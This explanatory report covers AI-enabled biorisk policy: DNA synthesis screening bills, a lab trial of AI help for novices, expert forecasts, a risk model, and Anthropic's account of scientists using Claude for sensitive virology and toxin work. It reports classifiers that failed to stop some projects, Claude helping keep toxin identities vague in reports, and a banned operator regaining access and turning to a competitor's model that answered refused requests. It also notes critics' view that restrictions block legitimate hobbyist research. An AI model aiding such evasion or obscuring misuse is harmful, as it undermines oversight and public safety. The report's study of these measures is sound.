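On June 3, 2026, scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and of the equipment for making them, as well as record-keeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and the Nobel laureate David Baker, a protein designer (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). Some members of the gene synthesis consortium also signed.

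The letter calls screening one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures available. The claim that it is among the least restrictive is easier to defend, because most customers would notice little and nobody would have to give up a line of research. The evidence for its effectiveness is thinner, since the only large test of suppliers went badly. A mandate would have to improve screening as well as expand it.

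The AI executives gave up little by signing. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers rather than model developers. The suppliers' support is more informative because they would pay for the screening.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026, with Democrat Amy Klobuchar as a cosponsor. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would also have NIST set up a "sandbox" where developers could test biosecurity tools, and have the executive branch review federal biosecurity powers and start to fill the gaps.

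A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31, sponsored by Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), its purpose is to improve the security of DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. ChinaTalk describes it as narrower than the Senate bill.

NTI wants Congress to merge the two. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer receives federal money. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screeners against sequences that include AI-designed ones. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce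 them.

A law would also last longer than a policy. The 2024 framework lost its force after one change of administration, and a future president could revise the November policy just as easily. ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, warned of this "policy whiplash" in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). Suppliers will not spend much on screening if they expect the demand for it to disappear at the next election.

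California's Assembly Bill 1864 would introduce similar requirements within the state without waiting for Congress. Gammack gives California credit for acting but would prefer one national rule, because suppliers would struggle with 50 different state rules and customers could order from elsewhere.

### Suppliers abroad

Customers can also order from other countries. ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. This is a share of companies, not sales, and it doesn't show how many of them screen orders. Even a perfect American law would leave a large share of providers for other governments to regulate.

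*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares US efforts with parallel ones in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is voluntary, but it is meant for everyone who makes or uses synthetic DNA in the country, whatever their funding. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal requirement. Such a law would cover private buyers, whom the US policy leaves out.

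Hopkins thinks the United States could spread screening without negotiating a treaty. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities will need certification, and once it has paid for the software and trained its staff, it may find it simpler to screen all its customers. The effect depends on how much a supplier values the American market. Suppliers that sell only to local customers can ignore US rules, and they weaken the screening system.

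ChinaTalk therefore recommends adding screening to the agenda for talks on AI between the United States and China. It argues that screening is a narrow subject, that each side can check the other's compliance relatively easily, and that neither has a strong reason to object. Screening also places little burden on AI developers, so neither government would have to slow its own AI industry. This seems a realistic subject for two rivals, because an epidemic that began with an unchecked order in either country would threaten both. But the most convincing way to verify compliance is to place test orders, and each government would have to let the other's investigators, or a neutral body it trusts, place them with its companies.

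A common technical standard would make any agreement easier. Hopkins recommends aligning US requirements with those of the International Organization for Standardization. A supplier could then satisfy several governments with one procedure. A small country that buys most of its DNA abroad could ask for certification under that standard instead of writing its own.

### Cost, incumbents and outdated lists

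Critics of compulsory screening worry first about cost. Software and reviews cost money, and if every supplier has to screen, customers will pay much of the bill. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who raised the alarm about mirror life, welcomes the November policy but expects it to create a lot of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. Delays may bother scientists more than prices, since a student whose order is held for a two-week review loses that time on an experiment.

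Supporters reply that a universal rule at least spreads the cost fairly. At present, careful companies bear the cost of screening, which gives careless competitors an advantage. The NTI article notes that the policy's preamble acknowledges this problem. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers, which is sensible because researchers who find screening too burdensome will look for ways to avoid it. Suppliers could also reduce delays by reviewing regular customers once and keeping the result on file. They would still have to check each sequence, since someone with harmful intent can gain control of a trusted account.

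Large suppliers may also benefit from rules that their smaller rivals find hard to meet. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole American market, although Gammack notes that companies do not usually ask to be regulated. These companies have a legitimate reason to support the legislation, because competitors do undercut them, but they would also gain if it kept new firms out. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it, among the main challenges for screening policy.

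Free or shared tools are the best protection against this. Tessa Alexanian, who now runs Sentinel Bio's program on DNA security, spent several years building an open-source screening tool and encouraging suppliers around the world to use it. Hopkins suggests expanding the US industry of independent screening companies, so that small suppliers can buy screening instead of developing it themselves. Regulators can also help by judging screeners by what they detect. Under NIST's capability-based benchmarks, a newcomer with a better method could qualify without copying established firms' software.

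The third complaint is that laws become outdated. *Double-Edged DNA*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology in the early years of screening, argued that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves quickly. It preferred voluntary guidelines, with government policies to encourage good behavior. Suppliers worked under voluntary guidelines for more than a decade, and the MIT test is some evidence that this approach fell short. The essay was still right that regulation can lag behind technology, since a list that was complete when officials approved it may miss what an AI model designs a few months later.

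Congress can avoid this by leaving the details out of the law. ARI recommends that Congress require regular updates to the screening standards, so that agencies can adapt them without new legislation. NTI's proposal includes reviews every two years for the same purpose, while the November policy calls for a review at least every four years. Even two years is a long time in AI, so the list of sequences and the tests of screeners will have to change much more often than the rules that refer to them.

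A rule based on function would stay useful longer than a list, because it would cover new designs that pose known dangers. But suppliers cannot yet reliably predict what every unfamiliar sequence does, and Ram's account of the missing guidance shows how hard it is to comply with a standard nobody has spelled out. Until prediction improves, suppliers will probably need a list for known threats and software that estimates function for the rest, with a person to review the doubtful cases.

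Screening may also become less valuable in general. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a foundation that has championed screening, write that they had to change their strategy because of technical advances in biology and AI over six months, and that many current screening protocols may be inadequate without updates. They expect new software and wider rules to solve the problem, but say they would give screening lower priority if it turned out less robust than they had hoped. The foundation has also started a program on other supplies and services, beginning with contract research organizations, automated laboratories and live pathogens.

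Gronvall also points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it synthesized from scratch, so screening orders covers only some of the routes to a dangerous pathogen. She considers screening necessary but would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defenses against pandemics.

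## What a laboratory trial found and what experts forecast

The value of a supplier's check or a laboratory license depends partly on what an untrained person could do without it. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 novices a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to attempt harmless versions of the work involved in building a virus. Half could also consult AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind.

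### What the novices managed to do

Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

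All participants worked in four-hour sessions, five days a week. Staff set goals and taught safety but gave no technical instructions. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

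| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference in overall completion means very little, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. The results for growing cells suggest more strongly that AI helped. If AI made no difference, a gap this large in its favor would arise about 6% of the time among all participants, and about 2.5% of the time among those who attended nearly every session. However, the second comparison leaves out people who gave up, and growing cells was only one of several tasks tested separately.

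Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two simpler ones in measurement and handling liquids. They estimate that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped somewhat, but it may have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success, and it is unlikely to have tripled it. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

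AI users tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of them. AI users also mastered growing cells about six days sooner. In a longer trial, some AI users might have finished tasks they had only partly completed.

### Why high test scores did not carry over to the laboratory

The models available to the AI group included OpenAI's o3, which had already outscored professional virologists on a written test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its troubleshooting questions require test-takers to pick every correct answer from a list. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. On the test's text-only questions, the best score rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as expert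 virologists.

But experts wrote those questions, in technical language. A novice whose experiment is failing must notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and recognize a bad answer, largely alone. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task. People who used AI heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used it little, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

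Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

AI makes a much clearer difference to work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a set of biology tests that included the Virology Capabilities Test. The exception was a long written virology exercise, on which novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the subject, which probably explains why AI didn't help. When such a paper is already public, a patient reader may be able to learn most of what a model refuses to explain.

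The computer results also differ from those of earlier studies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 45 participants drew up plans for a biological attack. Teams with AI and the internet did not score significantly higher than teams with the internet alone. Since then, strong evidence has emerged that AI helps people answer difficult biological questions, but there is still only weak evidence that it helps them carry out laboratory work.

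### What the trial cannot rule out

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual completion rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

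The trial is more informative about how many additional people might succeed. A rough calculation from the counts puts AI's effect on the completion rate between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 7. Even doubling such a low completion rate would have added only a few successful novices per hundred.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in several ways. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and let participants attempt stages separately without joining them into one continuous project. Participants also did not have to hide their work or handle anything that could start an epidemic.

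In other ways the trial was harder than a real attack. An attacker can work more than four hours a day, continue for a year and study at home, which the trial's rules forbade. An attacker may also be more gifted or more determined than the average volunteer, and one success could be enough, so average results are a poor guide to the risk.

The models have changed too. GPT-5 became available to participants only on day 28, and developers have released several generations since. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one with trained biologists, who can ask better questions and spot more of a model's mistakes. The nearest substitute is a written exercise that Anthropic ran in 2026 with PhD-level biologists. Those who used Anthropic's model scored 0.64 and those who had only the internet scored 0.37, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

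The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance and assessed samples blind, so the funders' preferences were unlikely to affect the result.

### What it implies for controls on materials, training and laboratories

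Everyone in the trial received what most societal measures are meant to withhold, so the results give a rough idea of what novices can do once those measures have failed. Nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, and five of those nine had no help from AI.

This is a good argument for controls outside the model. A model that refused every harmful request would not have stopped the five who used only the internet, whereas a locked laboratory or a supplier's refusal would have stopped all nine. The trial does not show that one student in 17 could make a weapon, because its tasks were simpler and its virus was harmless.

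The trial bypassed such controls, so it does not show how well they work, but its results suggest where they might matter. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but did not ask for the right ones more often. Mistakes in the trial slowed participants down. A real buyer who orders the wrong materials has to order again, which gives suppliers another chance to ask questions. Better models could remove some of these chances by helping buyers order correctly the first time.

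The results only partly support the idea that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for people without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group learned to do it. However, only 6% of participants completed all three core tasks. Restricting introductory courses would probably achieve little, since novices can learn basic techniques from videos. It makes more sense to vet people who get supervised practice with dangerous pathogens, because videos can't replace that practice.

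Controlling access to laboratories may be the most useful measure. Even with AI, beginners in the trial needed many weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, and saving six days on one task hardly changes how long a landlord or inspector has to notice them. Contract laboratories could shorten that time more, because their customers do not need the skills that most of the novices lacked. Checks on those customers would then have to provide the protection that novices' inexperience provides now.

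### What experts expected in early 2025

Researchers have also asked people to estimate how likely an epidemic is, which a trial with harmless tasks cannot measure. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and protections would change that chance. The results appear in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

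| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but model safeguards and mandatory synthesis screening are in place | 0.4% |

If the risk stayed at 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic within ten years would be about 3%. At 1.25%, it would be about 12%.

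The experts' estimates for the two AI capabilities seem inconsistent. Far more people would be dangerous if half of all non-experts could make live influenza virus than if a model merely did well on a written test, yet the median risk estimate for the first case was slightly lower. Some of this may be noise, as the sample was small and the medians are imprecise. But the estimates suggest that the experts had a general sense that AI would raise the risk several times over, rather than a detailed view of how each capability would do so.

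In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the two protections together remove 0.85 of those points, or about nine-tenths. This is the most direct expert estimate of the effect of combining model safeguards with a measure outside the model.

The combined figure does not show how much each protection adds to the other. Suppose each one alone would remove two-thirds of the added risk, and that they fail independently. Together they would leave one-ninth of it, for a total of about 0.4%, which matches the median expert forecast. But the total would also be 0.4% if synthesis screening produced the whole reduction and the model safeguards produced none, or the other way round. The 0.4% is therefore compatible with the theory of layered defense but is not evidence for it. Only the separate forecasts for each protection can distinguish these cases.

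Both protections in the survey were also stronger than any in force today. The experts were asked to imagine that all frontier models were proprietary and had measures against "jailbreaking" (prompting a model to ignore its safeguards). Keeping all frontier models proprietary would require something, such as a law, to stop the release of advanced open-weight models, and a law is itself a societal measure. The experts were also asked to imagine that the major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, whereas the US policy of November 2026 covers only recipients of federal funding. Experts may have been too optimistic if they assumed that suppliers would comply with such a requirement, given how badly suppliers did in the MIT test.

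### How the forecasts held up

The experts expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did. Most thought the capabilities in the survey would arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then compared o3 with teams of top-performing virologists, and found that the model already matched them in April 2025, within months of the survey. AI could probably also perform strongly on long written questions about biological risk, another capability in the survey.

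Forecasters erred in the opposite direction when they predicted what novices would do with AI. Before the Active Site trial's results were available, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median prediction of who would complete the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
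|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because people who have practiced a technique for years forget how many ways a beginner can get it wrong. But the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

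These mistakes suggest that experts underestimated how fast AI's knowledge would improve and overestimated how easily other people could use that knowledge in a laboratory. A forecast of misuse depends on both estimates, and the mistakes do not cancel each other out.

### What forecasters changed their minds about

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters took the survey again, this time knowing the trial's results. They estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

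The forecasters revised their estimates only modestly, but a larger revision might not have been justified. The trial tested one obstacle among several, and many forecasters may have attributed most of the risk to something else. Their estimates include accidents as well as attacks, and what novices can learn from a chatbot does not affect the chance of an accident at a professional laboratory.

The forecasts also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the trial helped build a consensus. However, participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may simply have followed the group.

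Forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A fivefold increase in novices' success would therefore roughly double the estimated risk. This makes sense if forecasters believe that other barriers, such as the rarity of intent and the difficulty of getting materials, would still hold. They could also have been reluctant to move far from a low initial estimate, as people often are.

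The median forecast for a repeat of the trial was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a very narrow range given that one more success in a group of 77 changes the result by 1.3 points. The range shows how much the forecasters disagreed, not how uncertain each of them was, but they seem to have stayed very close to the 2025 result. Their record on the virology test is a reason to expect results that differ from their forecasts.

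The institute's two surveys are also hard to reconcile. In early 2025 the median expert thought the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the test, and by April it had done so. Yet the median starting estimate in the later survey was still 0.3%. That survey had a different mix of people, some of whom may not have known about the test result. Others may have decided that the test meant less than experts had assumed, which the trial then seemed to confirm. People may also react more strongly to a hypothetical event than to the real one. Governments should therefore be careful about treating "risk would rise to 1.5%" as a prediction that has come true.

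### A model with six parameters

In surveys like these, forecasters give a single number without showing their reasoning. Righetti breaks the question into parts in his report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. He considers only "lone wolf" attackers, meaning individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. That excludes states, accidents and weapons that do not spread, such as anthrax.

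He divides potential attackers into biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. For each group, the model multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get away with it and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the total by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and by the number of deaths the epidemic would cause.

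In the AI scenario, models act as both a laboratory coach and a planning coach. Models would count as reaching it only if a randomized trial found that AI enables an additional 10% of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus, and experts judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Where the table below gives three values, they are for biologists, STEM graduates and others, in that order. The last column lists societal measures that could plausibly change each parameter.

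| Parameter | Baseline | With AI | Relevant societal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | No change | Hardly any |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Limits on hazardous publications and data, vetting for advanced training |
| Share "caught or stopped" | 67%; 33%; 33% | No change | Synthesis screening, licenses, police, alert colleagues and neighbors |
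| Share of capable people who try each year, per million | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Norms, criminal law, deterrence, careful publicity |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | No change | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | No change | Vaccines, medicines, hospital capacity |

Model safeguards mainly affect the second parameter, the share of people who could make a virus, though refusing to help with planning could also affect who gets caught. Societal measures can affect every parameter except the number of people, so they can reduce the risk even if AI has already taught someone how to make a virus.

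Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1% in the AI scenario, before any new protections. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar but somewhat lower medians, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

### Who gets stopped, and what that is worth

The parameter that matters most for screening and policing has a confusing label. Read literally, it means that 67% of trained biologists get caught or stopped but only 33% of amateurs do. That would be strange, since biologists have better cover and make fewer mistakes. The arithmetic also suggests that the label is the wrong way round. Multiplying the rounded figures for the AI scenario gives a risk of 1.4% if the percentages are the shares who get away with it, and 2.4% if they are the shares who get caught. The first result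 is closer to Righetti's own figure of 1.05%, which comes from a simulation with a range of values for each parameter.

On the more plausible reading, existing protections stop about two-thirds of amateurs and one-third of trained biologists. These are judgments, not measurements.

These numbers can still help work out how much society would have to do. In this model, AI multiplies the risk by about seven. If society offset that only by catching more people, screening and policing would have to stop about 95% of amateurs and 90% of biologists, which seems out of reach. But society could cut the risk eightfold, without any nearly perfect protection, by halving the share of people who try, the share who get away with it, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.

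The combined benefit would be smaller if deterrence discouraged only the clumsy people whom suppliers would have stopped anyway.

The AI scenario may also overestimate existing protections. It includes models that help attackers get around DNA screening and avoid the police, but it leaves the share of attackers who evade these protections unchanged. If AI raised that share from a third to a half among people without a biology PhD, the total risk would grow by about another 40%.

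On the same reading of the model, biologists with a PhD account for about 70% of the baseline risk but less than 20% of the risk in the AI scenario, because many more amateurs become capable. Vetting in professional laboratories would then cover a smaller share of the risk, and checks by suppliers and contract laboratories would cover a larger one. Vetting would not become less valuable, though, because the risk from trained biologists also doubles.

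AI models from mid-2025 do not seem to have reached this scenario. The Active Site trial is the closest to the test that Righetti proposes, and its results make a gain of ten percentage points unlikely. The trial's tasks were easier than making influenza, but most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that success at those tasks would correlate strongly with success at making influenza. The trial and Righetti's model are not fully independent, since Righetti was a senior author of the trial and used a forecasting survey to build the model.

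The numbers remain extremely uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to nearly 13% a year. The share of capable people who would try is especially hard to estimate, because it concerns a handful of people among millions and AI could change who they are. A government needs to know roughly where in that range the risk falls to decide how much to spend, but it can compare protections with less information. Because the parameters multiply, a measure that halves the share of attackers who succeed also halves the risk, whether it started at 0.15% or 13%.

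## What AI companies see and whom they tell

The share of capable people who would try to cause an epidemic is one of the hardest numbers in Righetti's model to estimate. AI companies have related evidence about who asks their models for help with sensitive biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers hacking, fraud and surveillance, and also describes five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

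### Five cases without proof of intent

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that in each case, Anthropic suspected either a link to the government or military of a country where it does not offer Claude, or an effort to hide the user's identity and location.

| Subject | What Claude did | Context |
|---|---|---|
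| Chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain | A classifier blocked help with a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research from the same project | Civilian scientists had planned the work for a military institute |
| Bird flu and its adaptation to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing, all from Anthropic's weakest class of models | The group probably had samples of the virus |
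| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | A state-associated laboratory planned the work, which included weakening a virus |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalog of toxins and software to optimize them | A state-supported program wanted new painkillers and other drugs |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Helped with the research and with progress reports | The researcher asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in the reports |

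Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. Each project had a plausible peaceful purpose. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals, for example, can help health officials recognize a dangerous natural strain. Anthropic became suspicious of the chikungunya application partly because of the military institute. Military involvement is a reasonable warning sign but not a strong one, since armies also do defensive research. An AI company in another country could suspect the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick for the same reason.

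Scientists may not know what their work is for. According to Anthropic, most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If researchers inside a weapons program could be mistaken about their own work, a company that reads only part of a project's correspondence has little chance of establishing what the project is for.

Several news headlines, including The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, used the word "blocked." That word is accurate for the original chikungunya request, but Anthropic's classifiers did not stop the orthopoxvirus application and largely let both toxin projects proceed. Anthropic says it designed the classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. The bans came after the scientists had received much of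 the help they wanted.

It is unclear how much that help mattered. Anthropic estimates that its older models gave the bird flu researcher mainly clerical help. For the orthopoxvirus application, the newer Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. That probably saved an expert days of work, but a scientist with access to a high-containment laboratory could presumably have written a proposal without it. Most societal measures try to keep attackers from getting the necessary training and facilities, but the people in these cases already had the training, and some had the facilities.

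The five cases are not typical either. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research efforts and judged most of them to be ordinary civilian science.

### From an automated flag to the authorities

The chikungunya case went further through Anthropic's process than the others, and it shows which steps follow a public rule.

| Step | What happened | Basis for the step |
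|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | A classifier blocked the request in May 2026 | Anthropic describes its classifiers publicly, but not in enough detail to help someone avoid them |
| Human review | Staff looked at the request, then opened a wider investigation | Anthropic's judgment, with no criteria in its report |
| Account closure | Anthropic banned all the associated accounts | Published rules on how, and in which countries, people may use Claude |
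| Notice to other companies | Anthropic shared its findings with the AI developers affected | Voluntary |
| Notice to the authorities | Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities | Apparently voluntary, with no stated threshold |

Only the ban follows a clear public rule, and that rule may have nothing to do with biology. In both toxin cases, Anthropic closed the accounts because the users were in countries it does not serve. A scientist doing the same work in a country it does serve might still have an account.

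The ban also lasted only days before the operator of the service behind the chikungunya request regained access, and the research continued. Banning an account without further consequences is like blocking a DNA order without reporting it, because the person can try again.

Anthropic says that if users openly stated an intent to do harm, it would report them to the relevant authorities. A report about a lone plotter could lead to an arrest. But if a government is paying for the research, its police have no reason to intervene, and a foreign government can use the information only as intelligence. British and American protests, for example, did little to stop the Soviet biological weapons program.

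The information could still be valuable because it arrives early. Defectors exposed the Soviet program when it was already well established, whereas a grant application describes work that has not begun. Anthropic argues that early insight leaves time for policy action and, in the most extreme cases, law enforcement. It does not report what the authorities did with its findings on chikungunya, so outsiders cannot judge whether the warning changed anything.

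### Warning other companies

Some of the chikungunya group's work did not depend on Claude alone, because the service's operator also used a competitor's model that answered requests Claude refused. Other companies therefore needed the warning as much as the authorities did.

Suppose someone uses models from four companies, and each company has an independent 30% chance of recognizing a problem. If the companies act separately, the chance that all four close the person's accounts is less than 1%. If they share their findings and all act when any one of them recognizes a problem, the chance is 76%.

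Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose four companies each wrongly ban 1% of honest biologists. If they act separately, almost no one loses access to all four, but if they copy one another's bans, about 4% do. A company that receives a warning should therefore check its own records rather than close the account automatically. People who lose access also need a way to appeal, just as Steven Hatfill needed a quick way to clear his name after he was wrongly suspected of sending the anthrax letters.

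OpenAI and Google also publish reports on misuse, but these have mostly dealt with hacking, fraud and propaganda. If Anthropic is right that nobody, itself included, had published evidence on biology before September, that doesn't show there were no cases. Other companies might have found fewer cases, looked less carefully, or told governments in private. They may also have kept quiet because of privacy law or commercial secrecy, which the Frontier Model Forum names as obstacles to sharing.

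The US policy of November 2026 requires DNA sellers to report suspicious orders, but it does not require an AI company to report that its chatbot helped the same customer plan the order. An investigator may therefore learn of the order but not of the chatbot's help.

### Who gets more help

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that classifiers alone cannot solve the problem, because the same request can come from someone developing a drug or someone developing a poison. It sees trusted-user programs as the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. In these programs, a company considers who is asking as well as what they ask.

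Anthropic has done this on a small scale since at least May 2025, when it let some users work without its usual biological classifiers. Anthropic said its staff vetted these users manually, checking whether their organization was legitimate, whether they complied with company policies, and how well they protected information. A newer program covers the advanced biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and expected to open enrollment to scientists soon, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. OpenAI announced a similar program with GPT-5 for vetted customers in fields such as biodefense.

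An AI company cannot visit every laboratory, so it must rely on other institutions. An employer can confirm that an applicant works there, an ethics or biosafety committee can confirm that it approved the project, and an identity check can rule out an impostor. None of these checks shows what the applicant intends to do. Bruce Ivins, the Justice Department's suspect in the anthrax letters, would have passed all three. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's cases, who worked at real institutions with official support, might have passed them too, but a program would have turned them away because of their country.

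A government partner can help by checking security records that a company cannot see. Its involvement could also make access depend on foreign policy. A vaccine researcher in a country that has fallen out with the US government might lose a scientific tool for reasons unrelated to biosecurity.

People without an institution to vouch for them are the most likely to be left out. Sørensen, in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, writes that Anthropic's recent limits have frustrated many people doing entirely legitimate research, including hobbyists in synthetic biology. Small companies and scientists between jobs would face the same obstacle. A recognized community laboratory could vouch for them, if AI companies accepted its endorsement.

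*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* argues more broadly that rules should follow from data and careful study, not from vivid accounts of hypothetical disasters. It adds that Chinese models would soon make such rules pointless, because the rules would delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year. Anthropic replies to the first point with its own capability tests, which it says show that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor help available nowhere else. No published laboratory trial has confirmed this for models of that generation. The critic may well be right about the delay, but Toner wants society to use a delay of roughly that length to prepare. Whether the delay justifies the burden on honest scientists depends on whether that preparation happens.

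Restrictions would be less of a burden if companies applied them only where needed. *BioTIER (2026)*, the benchmark SecureBio uses to track refusals, separates catastrophic risks from dual-use research, borderline material and benign knowledge, and recommends different access policies for them. Under such policies, teachers and hobbyists would need no approval for ordinary biology, and companies could focus their vetting on a much smaller group of users.

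### Who checks the companies

Outsiders can examine a company's evidence only if the company lets them or a law requires it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 covers how the company selects external reviewers for its risk reports, when they get access and what their reviews contain.

SecureBio reviewed the biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It could ask follow-up questions and see evidence that Anthropic had not published. Such a review is a better check than reading the published report, because a company's conclusion may depend on an expert exercise whose details are too sensitive to publish.

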